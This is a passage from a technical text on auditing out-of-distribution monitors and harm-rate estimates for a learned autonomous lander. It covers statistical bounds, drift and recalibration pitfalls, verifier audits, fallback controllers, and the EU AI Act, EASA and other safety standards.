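Suppose 9,000 flights raised no alarm and 1,000 flagged flights were allowed to continue. The auditor finds two harmful out-of-range flights in a sample of 300 from the first group, and ten in a sample of 100 from the second. Scaled up, that is about 60 harmful flights that the monitor missed and 100 that somebody let through, or 1.6% of all 10,000 flights. Reviewing only the flagged flights would have missed the 60. Pooling the samples would give 12 in 400, or 3%, which is too high because flagged flights are overrepresented in the combined sample. The estimate of 60 is very rough, since two in 300 is compatible with anything from about 7 to 215 missed flights.

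Most flights below the threshold are normal, so an auditor has to check many of them to find a few that are out of range. If 2% are out of range, a sample of 300 will include about six. With an independent record, such as wind measurements from the landing site, the auditor can list the out-of-range flights first and sample from that list. Crashes are hard to overlook, so the auditor can also start with all the crashes and check which ones raised no alarm. This doesn't work for language-model agents that fail silently, because only sampling will find those failures.

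### What 300 clean cases show

Suppose the auditor samples 300 accepted flights at random and none was harmful. If a share $p$ of all accepted flights were harmful, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% at

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%. A common shortcut, $3/n$, gives almost the same answer. If the operator accepts 10,000 flights a year, a true rate of 1% would mean 100 harmful flights a year.

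Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful flights is below 1% requires 299 flights if none is harmful, 473 if one is, 628 if two are and 773 if three are. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same method to reinforcement-learning policies and finds that 45 clean episodes are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. It suggests adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible, but an auditor who does this has to account for the extra chances to pass. If the auditor passes the lander after 299 clean flights, and otherwise continues to 473 and permits one harmful flight, a lander with a true rate of exactly 1% will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

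The calculation also assumes that the flights are independent. If all 300 took place on 30 days, ten a day, flights on the same day shared the same weather. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives a standard approximation for correlated samples. For groups of $m$ cases with correlation $\rho$ within each group, $n$ cases are worth only

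$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. An auditor who has seen no harmful cases can't estimate $\rho$. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, a study of a dental treatment for young children, met the same difficulty and reported bounds for three assumed correlations. For the 300 flights, these would be:

| Correlation within a day | Effective number of flights | Upper bound on the harmful share |
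|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Selective review can be even worse. Suppose 3% of accepted flights are harmful, but crashes often destroy the log, so a harmful flight is only a quarter as likely to enter the sample. The chance of finding no harm in 300 flights is then about 10%, compared with about 1 in 9,000 for a random sample. A cautious auditor counts missing outcomes as harmful, so six missing outcomes in an otherwise harm-free sample of 300 raise the upper bound on the harm rate to 3.9%.

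An overall bound may also hide a dangerous subgroup. If gusty flights make up 5% of the accepted ones, a sample of 300 contains about 15. If all 15 are harmless, we can conclude only that the harmful share among gusty flights is below about 18%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients before trusting a report that it found none. Both questions apply to agents, whose mistakes may not be noticed until weeks later.

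### Estimating harm with few labels or none

Labels cost money, so several methods try to detect falling accuracy without them. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) combines twelve measures of a classifier's confidence to estimate the probability that each answer is correct. It then tests whether the average estimate on new data is no more than a chosen margin below the average on the original test data. In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with the margin set to zero, the filter sometimes approved models whose accuracy had fallen, but never by more than three percentage points.

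The method works only if the confidence measures relate to accuracy on the new data as they did on the test data. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee otherwise, and advise checking a small labelled sample from time to time. If the filter overestimates accuracy by one point on the test data and by four on the new data, the operator should reduce a margin of five points to two. Pouget and colleagues also warn that the filter estimates average accuracy, which isn't enough where single errors can be serious. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method based on disagreement between models. It is meant to ignore harmless shifts, but its guarantee also depends on assumptions about how the data change.

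A compromise is to let an automatic judge label everything and have people correct it on a small sample. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, take this approach. In its simplest form, the estimated harm rate is

$$\hat R = J_{\text{unreviewed}} + (H_{\text{sample}} - J_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $J$ is the share of cases that the judge considers harmful and $H$ is the share that people do. If the judge flags 2% of 10,000 unreviewed runs, and in a reviewed sample of 300 it flags six where people find nine, the estimate is 2% + (3% − 2%) = 3%. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however bad the judge is, as long as the sample is representative. A better judge makes the estimate more precise.

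### When accepted cases become the new normal

Operators often add recent cases to a monitor's reference or calibration data, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili conversations, so that the monitor stops raising alarms about harmless changes. This may also cause the monitor to treat slow deterioration as normal.

Suppose the lander's engine is wearing out, and the average score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation every month. The scores follow a bell curve, and each month the operator resets the threshold to the level that 5% of the previous month's flights exceeded. About 6% of flights then raise an alarm every month, so nothing seems wrong. If the operator had kept the original threshold, about 77% of flights would raise an alarm after two years.

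Retraining the policy or the detector on accepted flights has a similar effect. The new training data include flights that ended well by luck, and the detector learns to treat them as typical.

A frozen reference set guards against this. The operator keeps the original calibration flights unchanged and scores new flights against them with the original detector, alongside the updated version in use. If the two detectors increasingly disagree, somebody has to find out why. A frozen set becomes outdated when, for instance, engineers fit a better engine. Replacing it should require the same evidence as widening the specified range, and the operator should keep the old set for comparison.

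### How a better policy can spoil an audit

Improvement in the agent can also mislead an auditor. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied verifiers, which are models that check one aspect of another system's output. Suppose a good landing has to be soft and on the pad, and a verifier scores only softness. An auditor tests it on the current policy's flights by measuring how well its scores separate good landings from failed ones. The result is

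$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of failed landings that were soft but missed the pad, $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well the verifier separates good landings from hard ones, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it separates good landings from soft ones off the pad. A perfect softness verifier has $A_{\text{own}} = 1$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.5$, so its AUROC is $1 - q/2$. If 20% of failed landings are soft, its AUROC is 0.90. Once the policy has learned to land softly and 90% of its failures are soft, the same verifier's AUROC falls to 0.55.

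Cieślak and Łubiński found this pattern in an engine-design task. Training raised the policy's success rate from 2.6% to 9.5%, while the AUROC of a verifier that checked whether designs were feasible fell from 0.80 to 0.51. In separate tests, such verifiers could still recognise infeasible designs very well.

An auditor who trusted the falling score might retrain the verifier on the new policy's outputs. A test of this used the task of designing heart-signal software to fit a device's limits on speed and memory. The original verifier recognised designs over the limits perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. Retraining it on recent outputs labelled by overall success lowered its AUROC on the earlier policy's designs to between 0.52 and 0.91. When the retrained verifier was used to pick the best of 16 designs, violations of the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

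Even with better labels, which recorded whether each design met the limits, the AUROC fell to 0.77 in one of four settings because the improved policy produced too few violations to learn from. Mixing in an equal number of the earlier policy's designs kept the AUROC at 1.00 in all four settings. The retraining experiments used small verifiers and a single benchmark, so the size of the drop may differ for large models, but the formula holds for any verifier.

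The frozen reference set should therefore include labelled failures from earlier policies as well as normal flights. New failures take longer to collect as the policy improves. If one in 20 failed landings is a hard landing, an auditor has to label about 1,000 failures to find 50.

### A rule for withdrawing acceptance

The operator has to decide what happens when the evidence is unclear. Zhang and colleagues raise an alarm only when a lower bound on the average harm rate exceeds an upper bound on the original rate by more than a tolerated amount. This limits false alarms, but the agent keeps running until there is strong evidence of harm. Their average also covers the whole deployment, so it responds slowly to recent changes. If the harm rate is 1% for 900 days and then jumps to 5%, the average takes another 300 days to reach 2%.

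*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that lets a model continue only with evidence that its recent error rate is low enough. The controller takes a random sample of recent cases, obtains the correct labels, and calculates an upper bound on the error rate, called a risk certificate. If this bound exceeds a set limit, the controller hands cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and schedules a return to an earlier model or retraining.

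The test used three streams of images whose source or style changed over time, with an error limit of 20% and labels that arrived 50 steps late. The table shows the number of safety violations, with the total operating cost in arbitrary units in brackets.

| Image stream | Alarms without a response | Controller without the certificate | Controller with the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples from several hospitals | 46 (3.2) | 7 (18.7) | 0 (24.6) |
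| Photographs, sketches and paintings | 63 (4.1) | 11 (22.5) | 1 (29.8) |
| Artificially altered pictures | 52 (2.6) | 8 (16.8) | 0 (21.2) |

The certificate removed nearly all the remaining violations and raised the controller's cost by a quarter to a third. But a 20% limit is very loose for anything that can crash, and tighter limits need far more labels.

Behera and Payal show how quickly the number of labels needed grows. Their monitor checks the harm rate separately for each group of users after every new outcome. It approves an update if every group's upper bound is at or below the limit, rejects it if any group's lower bound is above the limit, and otherwise reports that the evidence is inconclusive. Checking this often requires wide bounds. With one group and 95% confidence, 300 cases without harm give an upper bound of about 16%, compared with 1% for a single check planned in advance.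 With a limit of 15%, the monitor reliably separated safe from harmful updates within 20,000 observations in only four of the 18 combinations of harm rate, group size and missing data they tested.

An e-process can need far fewer audits if none of them finds harm. An operator who bets everything on each accepted case being harmless can show a harm rate below 1% after 299 harmless cases in a row, and can check the evidence after each case. But the first harmful case wipes out all the evidence, so more cautious bets are usually better. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns against presenting certificates for AI agents as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on assumptions that audits don't test.

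In the image tasks that Lamaakal and colleagues studied, the operator can still run the model on images a person is classifying and check whether it would have been right. With an agent, when a fallback controller lands the craft, the operator doesn't learn whether the learned policy would have crashed. Fallback flights therefore can't show that the policy is safe again, and the operator would need simulations or supervised test flights before restoring acceptance.

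## What standards and regulators require

An operator's limits for accepting out-of-range cases may also have to satisfy a regulator. Some requirements are binding law, but published standards are usually voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes them compulsory. Drafts can still change, and research papers are not binding, though researchers sometimes describe non-binding guidance as compulsory. To follow most of these documents, developers have to define the specified range and monitor the agent in operation, but they can generally choose the detector and decide how often it must succeed.

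### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as safety components of certain products and software that screens job applicants. Three of these duties are relevant to out-of-range cases. Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risky situations. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use.

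Providers and the organisations that use their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act doesn't specify a detector or a detection rate. The *Post-market monitoring guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, refers providers to a general family of software-quality standards for designing the monitoring system.

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. An operator should take the date from the Act's current consolidated text, because the 2024 version and guides based on it may be out of date.

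The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends Europe's main aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include the duties on logging and robustness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing those rules and describes its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a response to that section. Article 108 doesn't cover the duty to monitor after sale, which is in a later chapter, but EASA asks for monitoring in operation in its own guidance.

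### What EASA asks for

EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper gives applicants an early view of future requirements, and EASA states that it isn't yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

It divides the specified range into two levels. The operational domain describes the conditions for the whole system, and the operational design domain describes them in more detail for the component that contains the learned model. The lander's operational domain might include winds of up to 10 metres per second. Its operational design domain could repeat or tighten that limit, and add limits on the policy's inputs. EASA's examples include the brightness of a camera image and blur from vibration. In exceptional cases, a component's limit can be wider than the system's if this improves the model.

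For the lander, a limit on sensor delay would be a useful addition because detectors did poorly on late readings. If every reading carries a timestamp, ordinary software can compare it with the current time and flag any reading more than, say, two steps old. The software doesn't need to compute a distance or make a prediction, but the designer must have thought to include delay in the range.

Under Objective DA-02, the applicant should write requirements for monitoring the operational design domain and the model's performance. The objective also lists "detection of OoD input data and data-recording requirements", so checking the specified range and checking for unfamiliar inputs are separate items. If the lander meets a wind that is within the specified range but was absent from its training flights, only the check for unfamiliar inputs should raise an alarm.

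*Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025), a poster from the German Aerospace Center, lists the same two checks and describes supervision of the environmental conditions as mandatory. "Mandatory" is too strong a word for a request in a concept paper, though an applicant seeking approval would find the request hard to ignore.

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) calls the second check "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. A performance guarantee from test data applies to inputs from the same distribution, so the system has to check that its inputs still come from that distribution. The report came from an earlier joint project by EASA and Daedalean, a flight software company, and isn't binding either.

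Under Objective DA-03, the applicant should define the parameters of the operational design domain and trace them to the parameters of the whole system. During development, applicants should pay particular attention to edge cases, novelties, outliers and inliers. In statistics, an inlier is a wrong value that lies among the normal ones, and the lander's late readings fit that description well. Under DA-07, experts should check whether the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete.

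The paper also recommends checking recorded data for drift, since the operating environment may slowly move away from the training data. Under DA-02, the applicant specifies what the system records. Besides what an audit needs, a sensible record of a departure from the specified range would include its start and end times and which values were out of range.

EASA also considers the reuse of a model in a new place, such as a function approved for one airport that needs approval for another. Its table of objectives requires the applicant to redefine the boundaries of the range and deal with the variations when collecting data. But EASA expects no new validation of requirements under DA-07 and lets the applicant rely on the earlier project's work. This seems odd, because DA-07 includes the expert review of the ranges, which have changed. If a lander moves to a windier site, experts should review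 its ranges again.

### Limits on critical functions

Aviation grades components by the harm their failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures to level E for failures with no effect on safety. EASA plans initially to accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below. For unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, the initial limit is level D.

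These limits may apply to detectors as well as to the systems they monitor. An autoencoder trained on normal flights uses unsupervised learning, so if a safety argument relied on it, EASA would presumably accept it only at level D, where a failure has only minor effects. A forward model is easier to classify as supervised learning, because the recorded next states serve as labels. Checking a measured wind speed against a limit involves no learning. Designers therefore have a regulatory as well as a technical reason to measure a parameter directly wherever they can.

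### Rules and standards in draft

None of this guidance fits the lander's policy well, because Issue 02 doesn't cover reinforcement learning or systems that act without human oversight. EASA addresses both in Proposed Issue 03. This is the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, and it explores operations where the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026).

The main industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. The table shows where each document stood in early December 2026.

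| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024; not binding | Supervised and unsupervised learning that assists people or works with them |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Published on 3 June 2026; comments due by 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposed on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | General requirements for AI that assists people or works with them |
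| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning that stops before deployment |
| Reinforcement-learning gap analysis for ED-324 | Draft; target date 30 June 2027 | What the standard lacks for reinforcement learning |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on NPA 2025-07. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected, so the eventual rules could cover something like the lander.

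EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the target dates for ED-324 and the gap analysis. The standard has already slipped six months from the June 2026 target given in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation to the US aviation regulator. The presentation reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot and limited the standard's first issue to level C and below for aircraft. For air traffic systems, the draft went one grade higher than EASA's concept paper would initially accept, so following the standard wouldn't guarantee approval.

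The presentation equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This works reasonably well inside the specified range, where a developer can measure performance on test data, but is less helpful outside it, where there may be no test data for setting a threshold.

At a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators can ask until the rules are final. They include what the boundaries of the operational domain are, what the system should not do, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator detects data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

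### What a coverage claim involves

A developer may also have to show that the evidence covers the whole specified range. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) write in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that EASA's guidelines require developers to demonstrate complete coverage. Complete coverage can mean several things, and some take far more work to demonstrate than others.

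Suppose the lander's range has six parameters: the height, downward speed, sideways speed and tilt at which the policy takes over, the wind speed, and the engine's strength. Dividing each into ten intervals gives $10^6$ combinations, or cells. Complete coverage could mean at least one test flight in every cell. Choosing flights at random would be inefficient, because a million flights would still leave about 37% of the cells empty if every cell were equally likely.

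Some cells don't belong in the range at all. With the braking limit from the certified safe set, a descending craft at height $y$ can land safely only if its speed $v$ satisfies $v^2 \le 1 + 4y$. A designer who specified heights of 0 to 20 metres and speeds of 0 to 9 metres per second, with no link between them, would include many hopeless starts. The share of that rectangle from which a safe landing is possible is

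$$\frac{1}{20 \times 9}\int_0^{20} \sqrt{1+4y}\;dy \approx 0.67.$$

In the other third, the craft starts too low and too fast to stop. EASA's concept paper allows for this by letting the range of one parameter depend on the value of another. A monitor has to use the same joint limit on height and speed, because separate limits would accept all of those starts.

A less demanding target is to cover every combination of intervals for each pair of parameters. This takes at least 100 flights, since any two parameters have 100 combinations, and probably somewhat more. But it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a strong wind, a large tilt and a weak engine. Developers should therefore state which kind of coverage they mean.

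Covering a cell doesn't show that it is safe, either. Showing that a cell's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 flights without a failure, so doing this for a million cells would take about 300 million flights. A developer therefore has to concentrate the tests where failures seem most likely or most serious, and justify that choice.

A test grid covers only the parameters its designer listed. If dust from the engine blinds the height sensor and dust isn't on the list, tests could fill every cell without including it. Out-of-distribution detection is useful here because it may respond to an effect that nobody named in advance.

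Researchers are still working out how to connect these pieces. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving limited guidance on translating assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the learned component. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues offered what they call a first rigorous characterisation of the specified range for such products. Kaakai also co-chairs EUROCAE's group on ED-324.

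### Road vehicles and other autonomous products

The road-vehicle standard ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives developers a structured way to describe the conditions an automated vehicle is designed to operate in, including the road, the weather and other traffic. A shared description makes it easier to tell whether a given scene falls within those conditions, but the vehicle still needs sensors that can measure them.

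ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera system misinterprets an unusual scene. It also covers monitoring vehicles in the field, so that manufacturers can find hazardous situations they missed during development.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) is specific to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it covers unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI. Field monitoring by equipment outside the vehicle is given as an example of something that affects safety indirectly. The specification does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, so a manufacturer would need other guidance for a learned detector that runs on a remote server.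 BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the specification to an example.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is a standard for evaluating autonomous products. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument should cover what happens when the product leaves its specified range. UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case. If an indicator crosses its limit, the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

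### No required detector or detection rate

EASA's objectives for the specified range, the AI Act's articles and UL 4600 don't prescribe a geometric or invariance test or set a minimum detection rate. The 2025 presentation of ED-324 doesn't mention either, and the road-vehicle standards leave these choices to the manufacturer.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum detection rate or require a particular formula. A minimum rate alone would be easy to meet, because a monitor that always raises an alarm detects every departure. The right rate also depends on how often departures happen, how much harm they cause, and whether the fallback works. Missing 5% of departures may be acceptable if they are rare and mostly harmless, but not if they happen every day and usually end in a crash. A required formula would soon become outdated, or suit some systems and fail on others.

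The drawback is that applicants can choose which faults to test their detectors on. Two lander manufacturers could both report 95% detection, one for stuck engines and the other for delayed readings, and the second result would be far more impressive. A regulator could reduce this problem without prescribing a detector by requiring applicants to test on a common set of faults with stated severities, and to report results from fault-free runs as well.

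### An assurance argument for the lander

Without a required rate, the developer has to derive one from the safety argument. Hodge and colleagues' 2025 survey of out-of-distribution detection in safety assurance identifies techniques for different stages of development and suggests where they can support such an argument.

For example, a lander might be specified for winds of up to 10 metres per second. It has no wind gauge, so the monitor uses a forward model's prediction error. After an alarm, a conventional controller takes over. The designers want to claim that excessive wind will cause a crash on fewer than 6 flights in 10,000. They can divide the claim into three parts.

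| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wind exceeds the limit on fewer than 1% of flights | Site records for 299 randomly chosen landing times, none above the limit | Future weather will resemble the records | A new landing site, a windier season or a site gauge that reads low |
| The monitor gives a timely alarm on more than 95% of those flights | 59 test flights in excessive wind, all with timely alarms | The test winds resemble those the craft will meet | Gusts that build up more slowly, or start closer to the ground, than those in the tests |
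| The backup controller lands safely after more than 99% of timely alarms | 299 handovers in excessive wind, all followed by safe landings | The craft is in the same condition as in the tests | A fault that affects both controllers, such as a weak engine |

An alarm is timely if the backup controller can still land the craft. If every flight without a timely alarm crashes, which is the worst case, the crash rate from excessive wind is below

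$$0.01 \times (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.0006.$$

Each piece of evidence supports its part of the claim with 95% confidence. Confidence that all three parts are true is at least 85%, because the three 5% chances of error could add up to as much as 15%. For 95% confidence overall, the designers would need 408 records, 80 test flights and 408 handovers, all without a failure.

More testing of the monitor would help most, because its misses account for five-sixths of the total. If the designers could show a miss rate below 1% instead of 5%, the bound would fall from 6 crashes in 10,000 flights to 2. Showing this at the original confidence level would take 240 more test flights, with a timely alarm in every one.

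The argument doesn't cover crashes in ordinary wind, such as those that follow an unlucky starting push. It also places no limit on false alarms, so the designers need a separate argument that unnecessary handovers are safe and acceptable. If they retrain the policy, the craft may fly through different states and produce different prediction errors, so they would need to repeat the test flights for the monitor.

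The designers could also turn the second claim into a safety performance indicator. At the end of each month, they would use the landing site's wind records to find the flights that exceeded the limit and count those with no timely alarm. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of four or more misses in the first 20 such flights would be about 1.6%. Four misses would therefore give the designers good reason to suspend flights in doubtful weather and re-examine the claim, even if all four landers had come down safely.
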